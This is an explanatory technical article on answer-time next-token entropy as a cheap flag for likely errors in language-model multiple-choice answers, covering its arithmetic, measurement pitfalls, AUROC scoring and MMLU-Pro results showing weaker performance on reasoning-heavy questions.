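# Answer-time next-token entropy as a flag for likely errors, and why it fails on reasoning-heavy questions

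## What the entropy at the answer step measures

Answer-time next-token entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible answers when it picks one. Researchers use it to flag likely errors on multiple-choice questions, since a wide spread suggests that the answer may be wrong and should be checked. The flag takes little extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities in order to answer. It works reasonably well when a question calls for a remembered fact, but it tends to weaken when the answer requires several steps of reasoning. The size of this drop varies considerably between models.

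### Tokens and the answer step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens: whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. It produces one token at a time. Before each one it computes a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

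p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to pick a token, takes the most probable one. The alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. After the chosen token is added to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the next position.

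*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) includes an example prompt with a question about how nitrogen can pass directly from the atmosphere back to the lithosphere. The options are lightning (A, the correct answer), cellular respiration (B), air pollution (C) and condensation (D), and the model must respond with only the letter. The answer step is the position in the output where the model produces that letter, and answer-time entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at that position.

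Answer-time entropy is easiest to interpret on multiple-choice questions, because one token carries the whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, contrast this with an open question about the capital of France. A model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris", or a full sentence, so the probability at the first token is split between different wordings of the same answer. Lettered options mostly remove this problem, and one can read the distribution over A, B, C and D as a prediction.

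### Entropy, with two worked cases

The entropy of a distribution is

H = −Σ p log p

with one term for each possible outcome. The quantity −log p is large for an improbable outcome and zero for a certain one, so it works as a measure of surprise, and the entropy is the average surprise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that one model gives the four nitrogen options the probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and that another gives them 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

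| Option | First model: p | −p ln p | Second model: p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lightning | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.40 | 0.367 |
| B, cellular respiration | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.30 | 0.361 |
| C, air pollution | 0.03 | 0.105 | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| D, condensation | 0.02 | 0.078 | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| Entropy | | 0.43 nats | | 1.28 nats |

With four options, entropy ranges from 0, when one option has all the probability, to ln 4 ≈ 1.39, when each has a quarter. So the second model's entropy is close to the maximum, even though one option is still clearly more probable than the others.

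A simpler measure of the same spread is the maximum probability, which is the probability of the most likely token. It is 0.90 for the first model and 0.40 for the second. The two measures usually agree, but entropy can differ even when the maximum probability is the same. Suppose one model splits its probability evenly between two options, while another puts 0.50 on one option and divides the rest equally among the other three. Both have a maximum probability of 0.50, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.24 nats.

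### The flag, and what it leaves out

To use the entropy as a flag, the operator sets a threshold, say 1 nat, and sends every answer above it to a person, a search engine or another model for checking. The first model's answer about nitrogen would pass, and the second model's would be checked. In *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) state the underlying hypothesis that high entropy should generally mark questions for which the model lacks the necessary knowledge or reasoning ability.

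Entropy is calculated only from the model's probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which option is correct. If a model puts 0.90 on lightning, with the other three values as in the table, the entropy is 0.43 nats. If it puts 0.90 on condensation, which is wrong, and distributes the same three small values over the remaining options, the entropy is still 0.43 nats. A model can therefore make a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with low answer-time entropy. False alarms are also possible. In the second case in the table, greedy decoding returns the right letter even though the entropy is high.

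Wrong answers can be very common even when entropy is low, and their rate has to be measured. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, a 2023 evaluation, compared two OpenAI models on practice material for the United States medical licensing examination. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time, but the older GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. On a four-option question, a probability of 0.96 on one letter limits entropy to about 0.21 nats, so almost any sensible threshold would have left both groups unflagged. Both models are long out of date, but the same probability can still go with quite different error rates in different models.

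A high value also doesn't show where the spread comes from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish ambiguity in the question, such as two defensible options, from a gap in what the model has learned. Looking something up can fill a gap in knowledge, but it doesn't make the question less ambiguous.

### Direct answers, written reasoning and two kinds of question

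Each next-token distribution depends on all the text so far, so the entropy at the answer step depends on what the model writes before that step. In a direct answer, as in the nitrogen prompt, the model gives the letter at once, and any working-out has to happen inside the network. With written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, the model writes out steps before naming its option. The distribution at the answer step is then conditional on those steps, including any mistakes in them.

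Questions also differ in whether a model can answer them mainly by recalling a fact (knowledge questions) or has to derive the answer in several dependent steps (reasoning-heavy questions). *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a large multiple-choice test of the same name, includes both kinds among its worked physics examples. One of the knowledge questions is what process produces the colours in a soap bubble. A solver who has learned that the answer is interference needs nothing else. The accompanying solution contains a fairly long description of the phenomenon but no derivation.

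Another example is a question about the angular magnification of a refracting telescope with two converging lenses 100 cm apart and an eyepiece with a focal length of 20 cm. The two focal lengths must add up to the separation, so the other lens has a focal length of 80 cm. The solver needs this value to calculate the magnification, which is the ratio of the two focal lengths, 80/20 = 4. The ten options also include 5, the result of dividing the two numbers in the question (100/20), so a solver who skips finding the other focal length will see a matching option and no sign of a mistake.

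Most real questions require both knowledge and reasoning. The telescope problem needs two remembered facts about optics before any arithmetic can start. Sychev and colleagues had a large language model label exam questions. They asked it separately whether each question needs highly specific knowledge and whether it needs complex reasoning with multiple logical steps, and it could answer yes to both.

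Errors can also involve both knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe how GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, answered a question about the underwater focal length of a glass lens whose focal length in air is 10 inches. The model set out the derivation in good order but subtracted the refractive indices of glass and water instead of taking their ratio. It got 26.5 inches, which was not an option, and chose the nearest one, 25.2. The correct answer was 35.2. The expert annotators classed this as a lack of specific knowledge, although the mistake appeared as a wrong step in the middle of a calculation.

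### MMLU-Pro

Much of the evidence about the flag comes from MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions in 14 subject groups. The largest group is mathematics (1,351 questions) and the smallest is history (381). Ten options are given for 83% of the questions. MMLU-Pro is based on MMLU, an older exam-style test that relies heavily on recall and has four options per question. Wang and colleagues first removed the 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight smaller models answered correctly. They added science problems from other collections, used GPT-4-Turbo to write more wrong options, and had experts remove faulty items. A little over half of the final set comes from MMLU.

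GPT-4o's 2024 scores show the effect on the balance between recall and reasoning. Writing out its reasoning instead of answering directly raised the model's score from 87.2% to 88.7% on MMLU, but from 53.5% to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. Many MMLU-Pro questions evidently need intermediate steps that a direct answer has no room for. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions in its comparison of confidence measures.

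Having ten options raises the maximum entropy to ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. A value of 1.28 is close to the maximum on a four-option question but mid-range with ten options, so raw values from MMLU and MMLU-Pro are not directly comparable.

The subject groups are also only a rough guide to the kind of question they contain. The soap bubble and the telescope both count as physics. According to the labels Sychev and colleagues collected, about 90% of the engineering questions need complex reasoning, and so do about half of the philosophy questions. A model assigned the labels, not human readers, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but each subject clearly mixes different kinds of question.

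### Where the idea came from

Interest in these probabilities grew out of work on calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

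Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got a much more favourable result with larger models. They mainly studied pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained as assistants. The largest had 52 billion parameters. They gave the models questions with lettered options, sorted the probabilities the models assigned to all the options into ten groups of equal size, and compared each group's average probability with the fraction of its options that were correct. For the largest models, the two figures agreed well across a wide range of tests, including LogiQA, a set of logic questions that such models find difficult.

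Calibration depended heavily on the format. It was worse when the model had to write out the full text of its chosen option, and worse again when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Kadavath and colleagues expected lettered options to help partly because each letter is a single token, which also makes the entropy at the answer step easy to interpret.

Pretraining may have this effect because it penalises a model more heavily the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model puts 70% on its top answer across a batch of questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its penalty by lowering that 70% a little. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made such easy improvements. They prove parts of this argument but present the whole as a conjecture.

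Good calibration is not enough to make confidence a useful flag for errors, because calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. In an example from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model that always answers with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot show which answers to check. The favourable 2022 result was for pretrained models. Training a model to chat disturbs the calibration, as Kadavath and colleagues saw in a brief test and Plaut and colleagues later found in most of the 14 chat models they studied.

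## Measuring the entropy and scoring it as an error flag

To test the flag, a researcher needs questions with known answers and a model that exposes its token probabilities. The researcher records an entropy value for each reply, marks the reply right or wrong, and checks whether wrong answers tend to have higher entropy. Seemingly minor choices about the prompt and the tokens can change the entropy considerably.

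### The prompt

The prompt should make the model name its option at once and in a predictable form. *Complexity-aware fine-tuning* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2025) used answer-time entropy to sort training questions by difficulty. Its prompt numbered the options and included the instruction "Write down ONLY the NUMBER of the correct answer and nothing else" at the start and again after the options. For written reasoning, the prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation with the number in double square brackets at the end, so that software could find it.

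Goncharov and colleagues also tried prompts that let the model return 0 if it did not know the answer. This changes what the entropy measures, because some of the probability can now go to 0 instead of the answer options. It also changes which questions are scored, because they excluded replies of 0, which name no option.

Small changes in wording may matter less. Plaut and colleagues tested two phrasings of a prompt that asked for a letter followed by a full stop, and found no significant difference in how well the maximum probability separated right from wrong answers. Adding one example to the prompt gave similar results.

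The model's numerical precision should be recorded along with the prompt. People often run models with the weights rounded to fewer bits (quantisation) to save memory. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that rounding the weights of Qwen3 models usually made their confidence scores worse, typically by less than 5%.

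### Finding the answer step

If the model follows the instruction, the answer step is the first token of its reply. But a model may start a sentence, such as "The answer is B". Suppose the first position has probability 0.60 on "The", 0.30 on "A" and 0.10 on "B". A researcher who looks only at the letters there would take A as the model's choice, with three quarters of the letters' probability. Greedy decoding, however, picks "The", and the sentence may well end in B, in which case the researcher has scored an answer the model never gave.

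Plaut and colleagues avoided this mismatch by generating the whole reply first. They then searched it for the first option letter followed by a period, such as "A.", and read the probability at that letter. If there was none, they looked for a bare letter or the text of an option. They graded the answer found by this same search, so the probability and the grade always referred to the same answer. A search for bare letters can mistake a word for an answer, as in "A closer look suggests C", where "A" is an article. A model can also name one option and then switch to another, so it is worth checking the extracted answers against a sample of full replies.

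Some replies contain no recognisable answer. Plaut and colleagues counted these as wrong and gave them a maximum probability of zero, which affected only 0.3% of nearly 600,000 replies. Sychev and colleagues discarded badly formatted answers, which made up less than 5% of their total. The choice matters more with a weak model, because counting unreadable replies as wrong and maximally uncertain improves the flag's score. Tao and colleagues saw a similar effect when a second model rated how much doubt a reply expressed. Small models often did not follow the instructions, and the rater scored those replies, many of which were wrong, as highly uncertain. The small models therefore did well on error detection without estimating their own uncertainty any better.

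Numbered options cause a separate problem on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Sychev and colleagues note that the numeric answer can be one or two tokens long. If the model's vocabulary splits 10 into "1" and "0", the probability of "1" as the first token combines the probabilities of options 1 and 10.

Suppose a model would choose option 1 with probability 0.45, option 10 with 0.45 and option 4 with 0.10. The entropy over these options is 0.95 nats. At the first token, though, "1" has probability 0.90 and "4" has 0.10, which gives only 0.33 nats. The other 0.62 nats come from the next position, where a model that has written "1" is equally likely to write "0" or to stop (0.90 × ln 2 ≈ 0.62). One can measure both positions and add the second term, but labeling the options A to J is simpler.

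### The whole vocabulary or only the options

Sychev and colleagues and Goncharov and colleagues calculate the entropy over the whole vocabulary. The alternative is to keep only the option labels and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1. If p_k is the probability of label k and m is the sum of these probabilities, then

q_k = p_k / m

H_options = −Σ q_k ln q_k

The remaining probability, 1 − m, is the lost mass. It belongs to tokens that name no option, such as "The" or a line break. The two entropies are related by

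H_vocabulary = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) + m H_options + (1 − m) H_rest

where H_rest is the entropy among the non-option tokens, after rescaling them in the same way.

Suppose a model puts 0.58 on A, 0.01 on B, 0.005 each on C and D, and 0.40 on "The". The whole-vocabulary entropy is 0.78 nats, but the options-only entropy is 0.18. Most of the larger figure reflects uncertainty about whether to begin with a letter or a sentence, which has little to do with whether A is correct.

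Rescaling can also hide that the model would hardly ever have started its reply with an option letter. If the options have a total probability of only 0.02 and A has 0.018 of that, A ends up with 0.90 after rescaling. It therefore helps to report m alongside the options-only entropy and to inspect questions where m is low. When m is close to 1, the two measures nearly agree.

Before calculating the entropy, a program has to add up the probabilities of each label's spelling variants. A vocabulary may contain "A" and " A", with a leading space, as separate tokens. If a model puts 0.50 on each, the whole-vocabulary entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for an even choice between two options, although both tokens mean A. If the program looked up only one of them, it would miss half of the probability.

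### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can compute the full distribution from its logits. Users of a commercial model depend on the provider's API, which usually returns, at best, the log probabilities (logprobs) of the chosen token and a few alternatives.

Entropy computed from a short list of top probabilities is too low. Suppose an API returns the top five probabilities for a ten-option question, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives an entropy of 1.23 nats. If the missing 0.10 belongs to the other five options, the true entropy is between 1.50 and 1.59 nats, depending on how evenly they share it. None of them can have more than 0.05, because it would then be in the top five. The underestimate is negligible when the listed tokens have nearly all the probability, so it mainly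 affects the uncertain answers that the flag is supposed to catch.

Google has withdrawn access to logprobs for its newer Gemini models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not return them. A reply said that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, wrote that they had stopped working on 2.5 too.

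Evidence about which OpenAI models return logprobs comes mainly from users' own tests. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got the chosen token's logprob from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other three gave a server error when the user asked for more than one. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4-mini. The chosen token's probability alone gives the maximum probability under greedy decoding, but it isn't enough to calculate the entropy.

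These requests seem to depend on switching reasoning off. Users in the thread set the reasoning effort to "none", and one quoted an API error message that reasoning models do not support logprobs. OpenAI's *Model guidance* still lists "none" as a setting for GPT-5.6, but the model page for its current flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only settings from "low" to "max". If the restriction in the error message still applies, Astra cannot provide the measurement.

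Forcing the output into a fixed format can also leave you without logprobs. A user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* received empty logprob lists whenever the API had to enforce a JSON schema, a machine-readable template for the reply. Such a template would otherwise be an obvious way to get one clean label. An older model without a reasoning mode may be easier to use. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that a request for 20 alternatives works on GPT-4.1 nano. Provider settings can change from one day to the next, so it makes sense to run a test request before planning a study around a commercial model.

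### Entropy or maximum probability

Maximum probability requires only one number per answer, so it can be used even when an API returns only that number. Unlike entropy, it doesn't reflect how the remaining probability is distributed.

Entropy and maximum probability can rank answers in opposite orders. Suppose one answer has probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and another is split evenly between two options. The first has the higher maximum probability, so it is safer by that measure. But its entropy is 1.18 nats, against 0.69 for the even split, so a threshold of 1 nat would flag only the first.

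If the option probabilities are well calibrated, maximum probability is a better guide than entropy, because it equals the chance that the chosen option is correct. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other options, which does not affect that chance. However, chat models are often miscalibrated, so entropy may do better or worse than maximum probability. Both are easy to calculate from the same data, so it makes sense to test both.

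### Preference for a label or a position

A model may tend to pick a particular label, such as A, or a particular position in the list, regardless of the option's content. Its entropy can then be low for reasons unrelated to the question. Reordering the options and asking again is one way to check for this.

The correct answer to the nitrogen question is lightning. Suppose a model puts 0.70 on A and 0.10 on each of the other letters. If lightning is option A, the model answers correctly, with an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the researcher then reverses the list so that condensation is option A, and the letter probabilities stay the same, the model wrongly chooses condensation with the same entropy. A threshold of 1 nat would flag neither answer.

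Averaging the probabilities for each option, rather than for each letter, reveals the problem. Lightning and condensation both get 0.40, and the other two options get 0.10 each. The entropy of this averaged distribution is 1.19 nats, which is above the threshold. The averaging has to come before the entropy calculation, because averaging the two entropies would only give 0.94 again.

Four options can appear in 24 orders and ten options in more than 3.6 million, so trying every order is rarely practical. Rotating the list puts each option in each position once and takes only four runs for four options, or ten for ten. Even these extra runs make the flag somewhat less appealing, since its main advantage was that it required none.

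### Scoring the flag with AUROC

Once each answer has an entropy and has been marked right or wrong, entropy is usually scored as an error flag by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

You can calculate it by hand for a small set of answers. Suppose three wrong answers have entropies of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2 nats, and three right answers have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives nine pairs.

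| Wrong answer | Higher than 0.1? | Higher than 0.3? | Higher than 0.7? | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 0.2 | yes | no | no | 1 |

The wrong answer has the higher entropy in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9 ≈ 0.78. The other two pairs both involve the wrong answer at 0.2 nats, which is a confident error. A tie counts as half a pair, and ties can become common when a model is so confident that many entropies round to zero.

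The AUROC depends only on the order of the entropy values, not on a threshold or on whether entropy is measured in nats, bits or another unit. Plaut and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which is based on the same pair counts, to check whether each of their AUROC values differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

### A case where the flag reversed

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the errors being scored tend to have *lower* entropy than the other answers. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) found such a case with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that takes images and text and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Singal tested it on 1,000 questions from POPE, which asks whether a given object appears in a photograph. The correct answer to half of them was "yes".

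The model gave a definite "yes" or "no" to 779 questions. It was wrong on 69 of these, including 34 false positives, where it said "yes" about an object that was not in the picture. Singal averaged the entropy over the tokens of each answer. This average had an AUROC of 0.392 for detecting false positives, so checking the highest-entropy answers first would have found them more slowly than checking answers at random.

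Singal attributes the reversal to a bias towards "yes". The model was more confident when it answered "yes" than when it answered "no", whether or not it was right. All false positives are "yes" answers, so they tended to have low entropy. When Singal counted wrong "no" answers as errors too, the AUROC rose to 0.554, only slightly better than chance.

Comparing "yes" answers only with each other removes this effect. The AUROC for false positives was then 0.492, so entropy was practically useless for telling wrong "yes" answers from right ones, and separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" would not have helped with the false positives. On HallusionBench, a harder set of questions about illusions, charts and edited images, the same model had an AUROC of 0.726 for false positives without that restriction. The reversal is therefore not a fixed property of the model, but it is still a good reason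 to calculate AUROC separately for each label a model can give, including the letters in a multiple-choice test.

### Setting a threshold

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but the operator has to choose one. In the example with six answers, a threshold of 0.8 nats flags two of the three errors and no right answers. Lowering it to 0.5 also flags a right answer with an entropy of 0.7, but still misses the third error. Catching that error would require a threshold below 0.2, which would flag two of the three right answers as well.

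The best threshold depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses c points. Giving an answer that has probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is better than withholding it when p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 0.50 for c = 1 and 0.67 for c = 2. If the probabilities were calibrated, the operator could use these values directly as thresholds on the maximum probability.

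Otherwise the operator needs labelled questions, meaning questions with known answers. The operator tries a range of thresholds on them and keeps the one with the best total score. Plaut and colleagues, who used this points system, chose thresholds from only 20 labelled questions. But a model that is wrong 10% of the time will get about two of 20 questions wrong, which is very little evidence for choosing a threshold. The labelled questions should also resemble the ones the system will receive.

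A flag's usefulness depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions at two error rates.

| | 40% of answers wrong | 10% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 | 60 |
| Right answers flagged | 120 | 180 |
| Flags that are true | 240 of 360 (67%) | 60 of 240 (25%) |
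| Errors among unflagged answers | 160 of 640 (25%) | 40 of 760 (5%) |

At the lower error rate, three out of four flags are false alarms, even though the flag separates right from wrong answers just as well as before. AUROC measures how well the flag separates them, regardless of how many there are of each. With a more accurate model, most of the answers flagged for review can therefore be correct even if the AUROC is the same.

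### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers, not how well it is calibrated. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total.

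Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose maximum probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Suppose this model gets 60 out of 100 questions right. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.10 in the 0.9 bin, where all the answers are right, and 0.80 in the 0.8 bin, where none are. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.38, which is very poor. The model from the previous section that always assigns a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has the opposite result, a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

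Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro with three measures of confidence and found that calibration error and AUROC were generally only weakly correlated, if at all. Their probability-based measure averages over the whole response, not just the answer step, so the result applies only indirectly to answer-time entropy.

Entropy has no calibration error because it is not a probability. Sychev and colleagues normalised and inverted it to draw calibration curves. One way to do this is 1 − H/ln K, where H is the entropy and K is the number of options. This gives a confidence of 0.69 for the nitrogen answer with 0.90 on lightning and an entropy of 0.43 nats, and 0.08 for the answer with 0.40 on lightning. A calibration error calculated this way depends partly on the conversion formula, so it should not be compared with one based on maximum probability.

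### Small samples and pooled scores

The AUROC from a few hundred questions is only an estimate. MMLU-Pro's history group has 381 questions. If a model gets 60% of them right and the AUROC is 0.70, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.05. If the model got 90% right, the margin would be about ±0.10, because there would be only 38 wrong answers to compare with the right ones. On all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, with 60% right, it would be about ±0.01.

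This especially affects comparisons between subjects. Two subjects of that size, each with 60% right answers and an AUROC near 0.70, would have to differ by about 0.08 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Among 14 subjects, chance alone should produce a larger gap than that between the highest and the lowest. The POPE results also rest on few errors. With 34 false positives and roughly 400 correct "yes" answers, the value of 0.492 has a margin of about ±0.10. The reversed value of 0.392 has a margin of about ±0.09, so it is probably below chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

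The bootstrap is another way to estimate the margin. It draws a new sample of the same size from the existing answers, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUROC. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the range. Neither method covers uncertainty from the choice of prompt or the order of the options.

An AUROC for a whole test can also differ from the values within its subjects. Suppose an easy subject has one wrong answer at 0.2 nats and right answers at 0.1 and 0.3, while a hard subject has wrong answers at 1.0 and 1.2 and a right answer at 1.1. The AUROC within each subject is 0.5, the level expected by chance. Pooling all six answers raises it to 6/9 ≈ 0.67, because most of the errors are in the hard subject, where entropy is higher. The increase reflects the difference between the subjects, and entropy still does not distinguish right from wrong answers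 within either one.

A similar effect may help explain why the pooled AUROC for Microsoft's Phi-4 in Goncharov and colleagues' study, 0.80, is higher than the AUROC in most of the 14 subjects, which ranges from 0.69 to 0.90. Pooling can also lower the score. When Singal combined the "yes" answers from POPE and HallusionBench, the AUROC for false positives was 0.432, with a bootstrap range of 0.386 to 0.478, entirely below chance. On the two tests separately, it was 0.492 and 0.662. A drop like this can occur if the test with more errors also has lower entropy overall.

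The pooled figure suits a system that receives a similar mix of questions and applies one threshold to all of them. For a system that answers only law questions, for example, the AUROC within law is a better guide, despite its wider margin of error. Plaut and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each of their five datasets and averaged the results, which also kept the largest datasets from dominating.

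## How well the flag works when the model answers directly

When a model answers directly, its answer-time entropy usually separates right from wrong answers better than chance, but less well on questions that need more reasoning. Published AUROCs range from below 0.5 to 0.90, and much of that range comes from differences in models and measurement methods. Guessing also complicates the comparison, because models guess more often on hard subjects and some guesses are right.

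### Four models on MMLU-Pro

In March 2025, Sychev and colleagues tested the flag on MMLU-Pro with four open-weight models: Microsoft's Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen, with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. A larger model, Mistral-Large, rated the number of reasoning steps each question needs as low, medium or high. The table gives the AUROC of the entropy for some of the subjects and for the questions rated low and high.

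| Questions | Phi-4 | Qwen 72B | Qwen 1.5B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Economics | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Psychology | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Engineering | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| History | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Low number of steps | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
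| High number of steps | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| All questions | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the link between entropy and errors vanishes where answers depend on reasoning, citing AUROCs of 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for mathematics. Both figures are for Phi-4. Qwen 72B's AUROC is also 0.10 lower for mathematics than for biology, but at 0.73 it is still well above chance and equal to Phi-4's best subject, so "vanishes" is too strong as a general description.

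Law is a stronger counterexample to the idea that the flag works wherever recall matters most. People often class it as a knowledge subject, yet it has the lowest AUROC of all 14 subjects for Phi-4 and Qwen 1.5B. For Qwen 72B it has the second lowest, after history, which also relies heavily on recall. For Phi-4, entropy in law predicted errors no better than chance.

Part of the trouble may be that law questions often test more than recall. The example that Sychev and colleagues give asks for the most compelling criticism of Llewellyn's distinction between the grand and formal styles of legal reasoning. A model that remembers the distinction still has to judge which of four criticisms is the most compelling, and it can't calculate the answer.

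Like the first question, their engineering example requires more than a remembered fact, but it also requires a chain of dependent steps. The current in an electric motor rises from 50 to 100 amperes, the magnetic flux changes by 3% for every 10 amperes, and the solver must find the ratio of the two torques. Torque is proportional to flux times current, so the ratio is 2 × 1.30/1.15 ≈ 2.26, which is one of the ten options.

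The reasoning labels measure the need for reasoning more directly than the subjects do, and they show a smaller effect. From low to high reasoning, the AUROC falls by 0.06 for Phi-4 and Qwen 72B, 0.05 for Mistral and 0.10 for Qwen 1.5B. With the yes-or-no label for complex reasoning, it falls by 0.03 to 0.07. These figures may understate the real difference, because errors in the labels would blur it. Mistral-Large was a poor judge of difficulty in another respect, as its ratings of the education level each question requires predicted the models' errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

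Switching models made more difference than switching to harder questions. Qwen 1.5B, by far the smallest model tested, had an overall AUROC of 0.70, against 0.52 for Mistral with 24 billion parameters. In physics, chemistry and engineering, Mistral's AUROC was 0.44, meaning its errors tended to have slightly lower entropy than its right answers. Each of these subjects has about 1,000 questions or more, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. It's unclear which Mistral model produced these values, because Sychev and colleagues name the instruction-tuned version in their introduction and the base version, which has had no training as an assistant, in their methods.

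### The same models, measured again

In a second study, Goncharov and the same four colleagues repeated the measurement on the same test set and got much higher values for Phi-4. They also published Phi-4's accuracy for each group of questions.

| Questions | AUROC, first study | AUROC, second study | Accuracy, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.90 | 80% |
| Economics | 0.65 | 0.85 | 68% |
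| Psychology | 0.61 | 0.84 | 74% |
| History | 0.58 | 0.76 | 62% |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.75 | 39% |
| Engineering | 0.58 | 0.74 | 43% |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.73 | 37% |
| Chemistry | 0.61 | 0.70 | 34% |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.69 | 47% |
| Low number of steps | 0.59 | 0.82 | 64% |
| Medium number of steps | 0.57 | 0.79 | 50% |
| High number of steps | 0.53 | 0.69 | 41% |
| All questions | 0.58 | 0.80 | 51% |

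The AUROC rose in all 14 subjects, by 0.09 to 0.25. Mistral 24B's overall AUROC also rose, from 0.52 to 0.75. Neither paper explains the change. Goncharov and colleagues cite the earlier study as support for using entropy but don't compare the numbers.

One possible cause is the prompt, which the first paper does not print. It may have lacked the repeated instruction that Goncharov and colleagues used to get a bare number. If the first paper's models often split probability between a number and some other opening, the whole-vocabulary entropy would have included a lot of uncertainty about wording. This is a guess, and differences in the software or in how the researchers located the answer could have had a similar effect.

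The two studies also filtered their reasoning labels slightly differently. In the first, Sychev and colleagues regenerated labels that a quality check scored below 8 out of 10. In the second, they kept only labels that scored 9 or more. The stricter filtering could have widened the gap between low- and high-reasoning questions, which grew from 0.06 to 0.13 for Phi-4. It can't explain the rise within subjects, because the subject groups are part of MMLU-Pro and did not change.

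The gap between biology and mathematics was nearly the same in both studies (0.18 in the first and 0.17 in the second), so comparisons within one study seem more trustworthy than the absolute values. An AUROC of 0.55 for mathematics is only weak evidence that entropy is useless there, since the same model reached 0.73 under different conditions.

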